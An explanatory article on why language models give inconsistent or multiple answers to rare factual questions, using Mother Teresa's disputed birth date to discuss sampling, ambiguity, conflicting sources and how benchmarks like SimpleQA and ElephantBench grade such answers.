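# Inconsistent and Multiple Factual Answers in Language Models on Long-Tail Questions

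## How models are asked factual questions and how their answers are marked

Sources on the web disagree about when Mother Teresa was born. The film database IMDb gives 26 August 1910, and a quotations site, Poem of Quotes, gives 27 August 1910. A large language model asked for the date may give either one, or both, and may answer differently on a second try. The same thing happens with prices, vote counts and founding dates. The problem is hardest to sort out on long-tail questions, which concern facts that few documents mention or few people look up. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the two Mother Teresa pages as source texts for one item in ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions on which sources conflict.

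The dates conflict because the 26th is Mother Teresa's date of birth and the 27th her date of baptism, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's question-and-answer page *Mother Teresa* (2008). Kathryn Spink's authorised biography of 1997, as quoted by the gospel station Praise Baltimore, describes the 27th as an error that a succession of books repeated because Mother Teresa took so little interest in what people wrote about her. The Catt Center's *Mother Teresa*, an archive page at Iowa State University with a biography copied from another website, still gives the 27th as her birthday and counts from it to place her death nine days after she turned 87. Each date is an account of the birth, meaning one of several incompatible values that sources report for the same attribute of the same subject. An account can be mistaken, as the 27th is, and still appear widely in the text that models learn from.

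### From a question to an answer

A language model does not look the date up in a table. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability of that token coming next. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so that the answer grows a token at a time. The probability of a whole answer $a$, made up of tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$, given the question $q$, is therefore a product:

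$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The two dates for Mother Teresa share a month and a year, so their probabilities differ almost entirely because the model gives "26" and "27" different probabilities after the word "August". The probabilities of all the possible answers make up the model's answer distribution. Someone who cannot see the probabilities can estimate the distribution by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears.

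Chat services usually sample, which means that they draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token instead. Temperature controls how much randomness enters. The model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token, and the temperature $T$ divides those scores before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

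A low temperature widens the gap in probability between the most likely token and the others, and a high temperature narrows it. At temperature 0, by convention, the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. As an invented example, suppose a model at temperature 1 gives the 26th a probability of 70%, the 27th 20% and the 25th 10%. Other temperatures would change those figures as follows.

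| Temperature | 26 August | 27 August | 25 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% |

A person who asks the question ten times at temperature 1 has an 89% chance of seeing the 27th at least once. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the same person sees the 26th all ten times and can't tell that the model also gives the 27th some probability. The ten answers would be the same whether the model put 51% of its probability on the 26th and 49% on the 27th, or all of it on the 26th.

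A model's output can still vary at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out for commercial model services. Computers store numbers at limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. When two tokens are nearly tied, that small change can be enough to switch which one is chosen. If a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, one early switch can change everything after it.

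Many services also trim the list of tokens before they sample. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to p. With p at 0.9, the 25th would drop out of the example above, which would help in that case. But the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists trimming among the ways models lose rare knowledge, because the right token for an obscure fact often has a low probability and is removed along with the wrong ones.

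These settings can differ within a single study. Pan and colleagues ran commercial models at temperature 0 and Alibaba's Qwen models at temperature 1 with both kinds of trimming. They then ran four open-weight models at both temperatures, and the share of questions on which a model gave every verified account changed by less than half a percentage point. Individual answers may still have changed a good deal, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others in the average.

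### Closed-book and open-book questions

A model's parametric memory is the factual information in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A closed-book question tests this memory alone, because the model gets no documents or search tool. In an open-book test, the model gets documents along with the question, usually passages that a search system has selected for it. Answering with retrieved passages is called retrieval-augmented generation.

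A model that answers "27 August" when given the Catt Center page shows that it can read the date from the page. If it gives the same answer closed-book, without the page, either the date is stored in its weights or the answer came from a pattern in how it guesses.

Closed-book prompts vary in how much instruction they give. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used little more than the question with the letter Q before it and the letter A after it. Pan and colleagues told models to state all the values they recalled if reputable sources disagreed, to give one value if they knew only one, and to say so if they knew none. A model that recalls two dates for the same event could therefore give one date in response to the short prompt and both in response to the long one.

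### Marking the answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring responses against a reference answer, which papers often call the gold answer. Some questions have several accepted answers, any one of which usually earns full marks. Mallen and colleagues accepted every value that the public database Wikidata listed for a question. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) give the example of a question about the city where Dante was born, for which the accepted answers are Florence, City of Florence and, oddly, Italy.

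Both groups marked answers by comparing strings of text. Kandpal and colleagues used exact match, which requires the whole response to equal a reference answer. Mallen and colleagues accepted a response if any part of it matched one. If the only reference answer for Mother Teresa's date of birth is "August 26, 1910", then "26 August 1910" fails exact match because of its word order. Under the looser rule, "August 26, 1910, and baptised the next day" passes, and so does "August 26, 1910, or possibly some time in September". "August 27, 1910" fails under both rules and gets the same score as a made-up date in March.

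Newer tests often use an LLM judge, a language model that compares the response with the reference by meaning. The judge in ElephantBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, receives the question, the verified answers and the response, but not the source documents. Its instructions, which Pan and colleagues print in full, tell it to identify exactly what the question asks for (a birth or a baptism, for instance), check the response for each verified answer, and look for contradicting values that the response presents as correct. It then assigns full, partial or no credit.

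Three graduate annotators marked responses from four leading models by the same criteria as the judge and agreed with it on 90% to 93% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 when two markers always agree, ranged from 0.82 to 0.88. The judge gave all four models slightly higher scores than the annotators did, by 1.4 percentage points on average. Because the judge and annotators disagreed on 7% to 10% of responses, a gap of one or two percentage points between models does not mean much.

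Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave their judge an extra label for responses that are right at the wrong level of detail, such as a year where the question wanted a day. A judge built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and one built on GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of responses. That figure measures only agreement between two models, on questions that each have one clear answer, so it is weak evidence of how well a judge would handle Mother Teresa's two dates.

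### What makes a question long-tail

Badhe and colleagues note that long-tail knowledge has no agreed definition. Benchmarks mostly measure it by either the popularity of the subject or the number of training documents that bear on the fact.

Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a dataset of about 14,000 questions, from facts in Wikidata. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object (for example, a film, "director" and a person's name), and they turned these facts into questions using hand-written templates for 16 relations. They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article, because counting mentions in the models' training text would have taken an enormous amount of computation and several developers had not released that text.

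They put the questions to ten models of the time closed-book, meaning without any documents to consult. OpenAI's GPT-3 did best, with 35% right overall but only 19% on the 4,000 least popular questions. GPT-Neo, a much smaller open model with 6 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), scored 15% on those. Extra size had helped mainly with popular subjects. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. Models could often infer a country from the look of a name, and for relations with few possible answers they tended to give the most common one, such as red for a colour. Documents helped far more than size. A GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters and one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph beat GPT-3 without documents on the same 4,000 questions.

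For each question, Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents in 2.1 terabytes of training text that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The search took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. The count is rough, since when they read a sample of 300 of these documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. It still tracked accuracy closely. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when about ten thousand did.

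Questions about rare facts do not appear to be harder in themselves, since human annotators with the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell markedly on questions that had had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had had few, most of which the original model already got wrong. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which would have lowered its accuracy slightly on all questions, but that alone would not explain why the loss grew with the number of deleted documents.

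Both studies cover models from 2022 or earlier. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on questions about rare facts, although their introduction gives a figure of about $10^{15}$. Neither figure is much of a guide now, because Calderon and colleagues found that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 often store rare facts but fail to recall them.

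Researchers choose where to set the cut-off between long-tail and other questions. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a question long-tail when its subject's frequency falls below a threshold. In their tests on PopQA, they treated frequencies between 10 and 100 as long-tail and those above 10,000 as frequent.

By that standard, a question about Mother Teresa is nowhere near the tail. But her name surely appears with 27 August much less often than it appears overall, and page views can't measure that. Document counts can, because they can be taken for a subject and an answer together, which gives a separate count for each answer. Some evidence suggests that the pairing is what matters. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count for the subject alone or the answer alone no longer predicted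 accuracy.

### When the second answer differs from the first

Suppose a model gives 26 August in one conversation and 27 August in another. This may be a random slip, in which the model puts nearly all the probability on the 26th but sampling happens to pick an unlikely token. If each answer has a 5% chance of a slip, eight answers will include at least one about a third of the time. A slip could just as easily have produced the 25th or the 28th, and greedy decoding would nearly always have prevented it.

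A model can also give different answers because the question is worded differently. For example, a user might first ask when Mother Teresa was born and later ask for her birthday. The new wording changes the token probabilities before any token is chosen, so greedy decoding doesn't prevent the inconsistency. The model may give the same answer every time to one wording and a different answer every time to the other.

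The model may instead have learned both accounts from its training text. If so, the 27th should recur across repeated tries and different wordings, while the 25th and the 28th stay rare. A prompt asking for every reported date may also produce the dates from both accounts together, as it did with 18 of the 32 models Pan and colleagues tested on this question.

Telling these causes apart requires several phrasings of each question and several sampled answers to each phrasing. Calderon and colleagues phrased each question in two ways and sampled eight responses to each phrasing at temperature 1. Differences among the eight responses to one phrasing come from sampling. A difference between phrasings counts as an effect of phrasing only if it is larger than sampling would produce. If an answer appears five times out of eight with one phrasing and six times with the other, sampling could explain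 the difference. The causes can also combine, so a model that holds both dates may give the less likely one only in some samples or with a different phrasing.

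## Why a factual question can have more than one answer

Sources give two birth dates for Mother Teresa because many of them repeated a mistake. A question can also have several answers without anyone being wrong. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has the answers Tbilisi and Atlanta, since Georgia is both a country and an American state. "Where is the Colosseum?" has three correct answers: Rome, Italy and Europe. A model contradicts itself if it gives two birth years for the same person, but not if it gives Rome on one try and Italy on the next. The table lists six reasons for a second answer, with a test for each.

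| Case | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | "What is the capital of Georgia?" (Tbilisi or Atlanta) | For each reading, a more specific wording has only one right answer |
| Answer depends on time or place | "Who has made the most three-point shots in the NBA?" (Reggie Miller in 2005, Ray Allen in 2014) | The same words, with the same meaning, have a different right answer on another date or in another country |
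| Several true answers | "Who founded Google?" (Larry Page and Sergey Brin) | The answers are all true together, and none implies another |
| Different levels of detail | "Where is the Colosseum?" (Rome, Italy or Europe) | The answers are all true together, and the most exact one implies the others |
| Sources disagree | "How many people died in the Wounded Knee massacre?" (153 or more than 300) | The answers exclude each other even with the reading, date and place fixed, and the evidence doesn't settle it |
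| Plain error in a source | "Where was Barack Obama born?" (Honolulu or, wrongly, Mombasa) | The answers exclude each other, and good evidence rules one out |

### Telling the cases apart

*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be the capital of the same Georgia. "Where is the Colosseum?" isn't, because the building is in Rome, Italy and Europe at the same time.

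If the answers exclude each other, the next step is to try rewording the question. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) requires a valid rewording to have exactly one right answer, which must also be a right answer to the original question. "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" meets both conditions as a rewording of "What is the capital of Georgia?" No similar rewording works for the birth year of the American abolitionist Frederick Douglass, which some sources give as 1817 and others as 1818. "What year did Douglass himself give?" has a single answer, 1817, but that is a right answer to the original question only if he was born in 1817.

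Tang and colleagues also treat two rewordings of a question as the same reading if they lead to the same answer. Oddly, this means that for a question about who won the mayoral race in St Petersburg, Florida, the 2013 and 2017 elections count as one reading, because Rick Kriseman won both.

The answer to a question can depend on when and where it is asked, even when its wording and meaning stay the same. For example, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1996 in Nigeria and 1959 in the United States. Zhang and Choi (2021) argue in *SituatedQA* that this should be treated separately from ambiguity, because people normally assume that a question is about the present and the place where they are, and under that assumption it has one answer.

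Whether conflicting answers count as a disagreement or an error depends on the evidence, so the classification can change. In 2012, an early report of a New Zealand vote on same-sex marriage gave 78 votes in favour, and a later one gave 80, which Pan and colleagues describe as a corrected tally. Before the correction, a reader who saw both numbers could not have told which was wrong.

### How many ordinary questions have several answers

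Most research on question answering before 2020 assumed that each question had one clear answer. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *AmbigQA* with 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Crowdworkers searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer and reworded the question as little as possible to fit each one. In the development and test sets, two workers did this separately for every question, and another worker checked and merged their lists unless they already matched.

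About half of the questions had more than one answer: 47% in the training set, where only one worker looked at each question, and 56% in the test set, which has more of the difficult questions. Many of these questions look clear. For example, a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out could refer to the London premiere on 4 November 2001 or the general release on 16 November. A classifier given only the questions correctly judged whether they were ambiguous 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common label.

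Min and colleagues sorted 100 of the questions by type, and some fit several types. In 39%, it was unclear which event the question meant. For example, a question about a couple's marriage in *Grey's Anatomy* could refer to their informal wedding in season 5 or their legal one in season 7. In 23%, the question could refer to more than one person or thing, and in 13% the answer depended on time.

Half is probably too high for ambiguity in the strict sense. Lee and colleagues rechecked 1,679 of the questions and found that 206 flagged as ambiguous by earlier methods were not ambiguous under their own definition. One of these asked where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and its answers were a peak, a state and a country that all describe the same spot. On the other hand, the workers surely missed some readings. When Min and colleagues compared the two workers' lists, the F1 score was 61. F1 combines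 the shares of each list's answers that appear in the other, and identical lists score 100. The merged lists were better, scoring 89 against the researchers' own judgements on 50 questions.

Zhang and Choi had three people label each of about 11,000 questions from four existing datasets to find those whose answers depend on time or place. Roughly 16.5% of the Google questions that AmbigQA also drew on had such answers. Few questions depended on place, because the original datasets' creators had often rejected them as unclear, so Zhang and Choi made more by deleting place names from existing questions.

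They then tested question-answering systems of the time on these shortened questions. A system that retrieved Wikipedia passages gave the United States answer on 24% of the questions that had one, but gave the answer for rarely mentioned places on only 3%. Only 42 questions had an American answer, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the system defaulted to American answers. Replacing a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2021 raised accuracy only from 7% to 12% on questions whose answers had changed in between. Further training on newer answers raised it to 17%, still below the accuracy of about 27% on questions with unchanged answers.

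A question with only one reading can still get several answers from a web search. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) collected up to ten Google results for each of 1,510 questions that AmbigQA labels unambiguous. Annotators found more than one answer in the results for about 25% of the questions. Contradictions must be rarer, since Liu and colleagues also counted answers that differed without contradicting each other. Some of the questions were also less clear than their label suggests. Google results gave both 2003 and 2011 as the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album, and the right answer depends at least partly on whether a mixtape counts as an album.

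### Covering every reading, or asking which one

A system can respond to an ambiguous question by answering all of its readings. For *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) asked trained annotators to write such answers, averaging about 65 words, for 6,316 of the AmbigQA questions. Each answer had to include the short answer to every reading and explain how the short answers relate. For example, a good answer to the question of who ruled France in 1830 explains that a revolution replaced the ruler that year, since a list of two names would leave the user wondering why there were two.

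In a small check on 45 questions, people who were given the list of readings covered 94% of them. People who had to find the readings themselves with a search engine covered only 53%. T5, a Google model, covered 28% with five retrieved passages and 8% without any. T5 is long out of date, but the human figures still matter because they show how hard it is to find every reading.

A model can instead ask the user what an ambiguous question means. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each paired with a clarifying question. OpenAI's InstructGPT drafted the clarifying questions, and people revised them where necessary. The paper divides the task into detecting the ambiguity, asking a clarifying question, and answering based on the user's reply.

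Models can fail to notice that a question is ambiguous, or notice and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested the two separately on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When they asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous, most recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they asked the models the questions themselves, typically more than 95% of responses contained an answer. The models most likely to ask for clarification, from Anthropic's Claude family, did so on about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding retrieved documents made clarifying questions rarer.

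Models notice ambiguity more often than they ask about it, but the gap is probably smaller than in these numbers. Most models did worse on the unambiguous questions than on the ambiguous ones, so part of their success at spotting ambiguity came from calling too many questions ambiguous. The study also counted a response that answered both readings of a question as a direct answer, although it hadn't silently chosen one. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were well behind the best available when the study came out, so current ones may behave differently.

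Lee and colleagues tried to improve the detection of ambiguous questions. In their method, one language model proposes up to ten answers and a second checks every pair for contradictions. A made-up answer tends to contradict all the others, whereas real differences in how the question can be read produce contradictions across the whole set, so they trained a classifier to tell the two patterns apart. On factual questions without documents, with Qwen2.5-14B proposing the answers, the method scored an F1 of 61 at finding ambiguous questions, compared with 45 for prompting the same model with instructions about ambiguity. Even this purpose-built detector still misses a good deal of ambiguity.

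Some of these failures may come from missing knowledge. Tang and colleagues use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the 2016 film has no second reading to ask about. They therefore distinguish the set $W(x)$ of all right answers to a question $x$ from the set $M(x)$ of right answers that a given model can produce:

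$$M(x) = \{\, y \in W(x) : P(y \mid x) > 0 \,\}$$

A model gives almost any text some probability, so in practice they ignore answers whose probability is negligible. To estimate $M(x)$, they repeatedly ask the model for all plausible answers. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should lead to it, then answers that question several times. An answer stays in the set only if the model gives it reliably. Even the strongest model they tested had far fewer correct answers available, on average, than the AmbigQA questions have.

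Lee and colleagues object to defining ambiguity relative to a model, because the label then changes whenever the model does. They are right when the purpose is to grade answers. Someone who meant the 1967 film gets the wrong name from a model that has information only about the 2016 one, even if the model's answer was reasonable given that information. The set of interpretations the model recognizes is more useful for explaining why it didn't ask for clarification, and for deciding whether it should answer, ask or decline.

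### Three hard examples

Frederick Douglass was born into slavery and never saw a record of his birth. In his 1855 autobiography, he guessed that he was born in about 1817. His first owner's ledger lists the birth under February 1818, and biographers now generally prefer that year. ElephantBench treats the two years as a disagreement between sources. But the ledger is much better evidence than a guess, so a strict marker could call 1817 an error. The answer "1818, though Douglass himself thought 1817" is good on either view. In one response that Pan and colleagues print, Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, came close to this by giving 1818 as the accepted year and 1817 as a date in some sources.

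Nobody counted the worldwide dead of the 1918 flu, so every total is an estimate. The copy of ElephantBench on Hugging Face has at least ten questions about the death toll, with different reference answers. The answers are 20 million and 50 million for one question, 50 million and more than 100 million for another, and 25 to 40 million and more than 100 million for a third. On the second of these, 30 of the 32 models gave both figures. The same response could earn only partial credit on a question with a different pair.

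Some of these pairs don't conflict. A toll of 60 million would be both "over 21 million" and "at least 50 million", so the two figures differ only in the minimum they set. Estimates of 20 million and 50 million do conflict, and the difference comes from how researchers made them.

In 2013 an Italian court convicted the fashion designers Domenico Dolce and Stefano Gabbana of tax evasion. The website Styleite reported that each would get one year and eight months of jail time, and the magazine InsideCounsel reported a 20-month suspended sentence. ElephantBench lists "active jail sentence" and "suspended sentence" as the two reference answers. But both reports give the same length, and the Styleite passage that Pan and colleagues quote does not describe the sentence as active. It leaves out that the sentence was suspended, meaning the designers would go to prison only if they broke its conditions.

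The two answers mostly give the same fact at different levels of detail, although a reader of Styleite would be misled. None of the 32 models gave both answers, which Pan and colleagues present as a shared blind spot, but a model that answered only "suspended" arguably gave the better answer. The date also matters, because Italy's highest court cleared both men in 2014.

Pan and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol sort the benchmark's 1,094 questions by why their answers conflict. The largest group, 459 questions, involved differences in scope or definition. Only about a quarter of all the questions involved direct disagreements between reports. The Columbine school shooting has a death toll of 13 or 15, depending on whether one counts the two gunmen. Leo Tolstoy was born on 28 August 1828 in the old Russian calendar, which is 9 September in the modern one.

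The wording of a question can also change how many true answers it has. Questions in ElephantBench often ask what was reported, as in "What birth year is reported for Frederick Douglass?" Sources have reported two different years, so both are true answers and the response should list them. "When was Frederick Douglass born?" has only one true answer, even if nobody can be certain of it.

### What a good answer contains

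When correct answers differ only in their level of detail, a model needs to give just one, at the level the user needs. "Europe" correctly answers where the Colosseum is, but it doesn't help someone booking a flight. The most exact answer is usually best because it implies the others, but a model that is sure only of the country should give the country rather than guess the city.

A question with several true answers needs a list, and the user should know if the list is incomplete. When the answer depends on time or place, a single value with its condition is enough, such as "Ray Allen, as of 2014". The date is especially useful in a closed-book answer, which can't reflect changes since the model was trained.

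Ambiguous questions are harder because both ways of responding, asking which reading the user means and giving an answer for each reading, have drawbacks. Asking takes up the user's time and assumes that the user can choose. Someone who asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* probably knows which film they saw, but someone who asks who ruled France in 1830 may not know that there were two rulers, and asking which one they mean would only confuse them. A conditional answer ("Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film, Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one") avoids this problem and works well for two or three readings, but not for the AmbigQA question with 46. Asking is better in that case and whenever the right answer depends on something only the user knows.

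If sources disagree, a good answer gives the competing values and, where possible, the reason for preferring one. But doing this every time can obscure the answer with trivial discrepancies and make the values look equally likely. Counting the sources for each value can mislead, because websites that copied the same mistake amount to only one source, as happened with Mother Teresa's birthday. Liu and colleagues' annotators still used this method more than any other when they had to pick one answer from conflicting search results.

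A good answer corrects a plain error, or leaves it out if few people believe it. ElephantBench sometimes lists such an error as a reference answer. Three of its questions about Barack Obama's birthplace list Kenya or Mombasa beside the correct answer, although his Hawaiian birth certificate settles the matter. A model that answers only "Honolulu" gets partial credit, even though its answer is complete and correct. The judge's instructions allow credit for explanations, so a model could probably get full credit by mentioning the Kenyan story and saying that it is false. That would be a good answer for a user who had heard the story, but "Honolulu" alone would be better for anyone else.

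## What benchmarks with one reference answer leave out

Most factual benchmarks have one reference answer per question, which hides real disagreements between sources. Their builders remove questions on which sources differ. A few disputed questions remain, and a response to one of them that mentions the second account earns no extra credit and may be marked wrong. A single reference answer does avoid one problem with ElephantBench, which penalizes models for leaving out a false account of Obama's birthplace.

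### Removing disputed questions

SimpleQA, from OpenAI, is a set of 4,326 short questions, and two later Google benchmarks build on it. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) required every question to have a "single, indisputable answer", so question writers had to narrow their questions until only one answer fitted. For example, "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be answered with either Chicago or the law firm Sidley & Austin, so the writer had to ask which city or which company. A question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name a season.

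Narrower wording deals with ambiguity, dates and levels of detail, but it can't make sources agree. To catch disputed answers, Wei and colleagues had a second person answer each question without seeing the first answer. They dropped the question if the two answers differed or if the second person thought the answer was open to dispute. They also required the two people's sources to include at least two different websites. The paper does not report how many questions these checks removed.

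Agreement between two people is a fairly weak test of agreement between sources. Suppose that nine in ten web pages give account A, one in ten gives account B, and each person copies the answer from a page chosen at random. The two answers match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so the benchmark keeps 82% of such questions, nearly all with A as the reference answer. Even if the pages split evenly, half the questions stay. Real searchers tend to land on the same few sites (Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions), which makes a match more likely than if they chose at random. But someone who saw both accounts could report the question as disputed.

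Some disputed questions did get through. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the LLM judge marked 56 of the answers wrong. The judge was mistaken about 15 of those, and the third person had made mistakes in 13, such as giving only a year when the question also asked for the month. The other 28 pointed to faults in the questions, so they estimate that the benchmark has an error rate of about 3%.

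Contradictory sources were among the most common faults. History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Other questions had several true answers. The Pacific National Exhibition, a fair in Vancouver, showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015, so either year is right. The share of questions with a second account is probably higher than 3%, because the check would reveal one only if the third person happened to find it. In the example with nine pages in ten, they would find it about once in ten tries.

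In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for questions whose sources disagreed. They first removed near-duplicates (119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded), questions whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their pages, and surplus questions on common topics. They then checked the remaining 1,218 for conflicts, using several models with search tools along with the original source links.

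When a question with a non-numeric answer was clearly ambiguous, or its sources gave more than one distinct answer, they corrected the reference answer if they could and otherwise removed the question. This removed 101 questions. For numeric answers, a model that could run code tested whether every source's figure was within 5% of the reference answer, and they removed the 44 questions that failed. The table shows how each step affected the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions a model answers correctly and the percentage it answers correctly among those it attempts.

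| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the check for conflicts | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove conflicts in names, dates and other non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Remove conflicts in numbers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add an acceptable range to numeric reference answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop questions that all the leading models answer correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The check for conflicts removed 12% of the questions, four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. Part of the gap comes from how Haas and colleagues had chosen the 1,218 questions. To keep the test difficult, they preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. A model is marked wrong if it gives the other account of a disputed fact, so selecting hard questions also tends to select disputed ones. The original SimpleQA had a milder form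 of the same problem, because its writers could keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong.

The 5% tolerance keeps questions whose sources disagree slightly. The two counts of the New Zealand vote on same-sex marriage, 78 and 80, differ by 2.5%, so a question about the vote would have stayed in the set. But the acceptable range that Haas and colleagues later attached to vote counts of that size is only about 1% either way, and 80 is the only whole number within 1% of 80. A model that answered 78 would be marked wrong, even though the earlier step had treated the two figures as close enough. The two death tolls for Wounded Knee, 153 and more than 300, differ by far more than 5%, so a question about them would have been removed.

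Google's FACTS Parametric goes further and treats a dispute as an error. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, started from questions that many users had shown an interest in, selected those on less common topics, and kept only the ones that five open-weight models all got wrong closed-book. Three people then checked each remaining question and its proposed answer against the web. They were told to rate an answer "Inaccurate" if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if the topic was disputed, with evidence on both sides.

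An annotator could fix a question with a simple correction that kept the user's original intent, if another annotator approved it. Questions that weren't fixed were removed, leaving 2,104 in the final set. Because one rating covers both false and disputed answers, it doesn't show how many questions were removed because of disputes. Calderon and colleagues also filtered their questions for unique answers, so this kind of selection is common even in research on what models know but fail to recall.

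### How the judge treats a second account

SimpleQA uses a prompted ChatGPT model to grade each response against the reference answer. A response is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer "in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged". It is "not attempted" if it neither fully contains the reference answer nor contradicts it.

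Wei and colleagues illustrate the marks with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst and adds, with some doubt, that Virgil van Dijk also scored counts as incorrect. The judge's instructions include further examples about the names of Barack Obama's daughters. A response that gives Malia and Sasha but expresses uncertainty passes, while one that offers them as one of three possible pairs fails.

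"26 August 1910, though some sources say the 27th" falls between these examples. Taken literally, it should pass, because it gives the reference answer and adds a true statement about sources that is compatible with a birth on the 26th. But it also names a second value in a hedged way, much like the response about van Dijk, so a judge that compares it with the examples could fail it. None of the examples involves sources that disagree, presumably because the questions were not supposed to have conflicting sources.

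Haas and colleagues found that this judge marked hedged responses inconsistently. They collected responses from several models, had the judge mark each one ten times at temperature 2, and read the responses whose marks varied most. Recurring types included hedges and partial refusals, and correct answers with added information. The high temperature exaggerates the variation, so the test identifies borderline responses but doesn't measure how often the judge errs in normal use.

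Their revised instructions allow a response to mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one, which the judge then marks. A response that never commits is marked "not attempted". The table applies the original and revised instructions to five responses about Mother Teresa, with 26 August 1910 as the reference answer. The marks in the table are inferred from the rules, because neither paper includes a marked response about conflicting sources.

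| Response | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| "26 August 1910" | Correct | Correct |
| "26 August 1910, though some sources say the 27th" | Probably correct | Correct |
| "Some sources say 26 August 1910 and others the 27th" | Probably incorrect | Not attempted |
| "27 August 1910, though some sources say the 26th" | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Not attempted |

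The revised rules work better for a model that has learned both dates and favors the right one. A model that reports both dates without choosing between them still gets the same mark as one that has no information about the date. Haas and colleagues reasonably chose this rule to stop models from listing guesses until one matches. A response that offers every date from the 24th to the 28th doesn't deserve credit, but the rule also denies credit to a response that accurately describes a disagreement between sources.

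A reference answer can also be so simple that a good, more detailed response doesn't match it. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, found examples of this in TruthfulQA, an older benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For the question of who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar", the reference answer is that nobody knows. A Llama 3.1 model, when free to write a full answer, explained that people often attribute the line to Sigmund Freud but that there is no solid evidence he said it. This response was consistent with the reference answer and more useful, but it was still marked wrong.

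Most studies that use TruthfulQA compare the probabilities a model gives to several ready-made answers, rather than marking answers it writes. The model passes if the reference answer gets the highest probability. Bang and colleagues judged that more than 200 of the failures they examined, about a quarter of the test set, could have been factually correct. Some of these failures probably had more to do with the style of the ready-made answers than with their content.

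Bang and colleagues separate two questions that a single mark combines: whether an answer is true, and whether the text the model learned from supports it. They call an answer a hallucination only if it has no such support. By that definition, "27 August 1910" is a factual error but not a hallucination, because many web pages give that date. The distinction is useful because a model that learned a false account needs a different remedy from one that made up a date.

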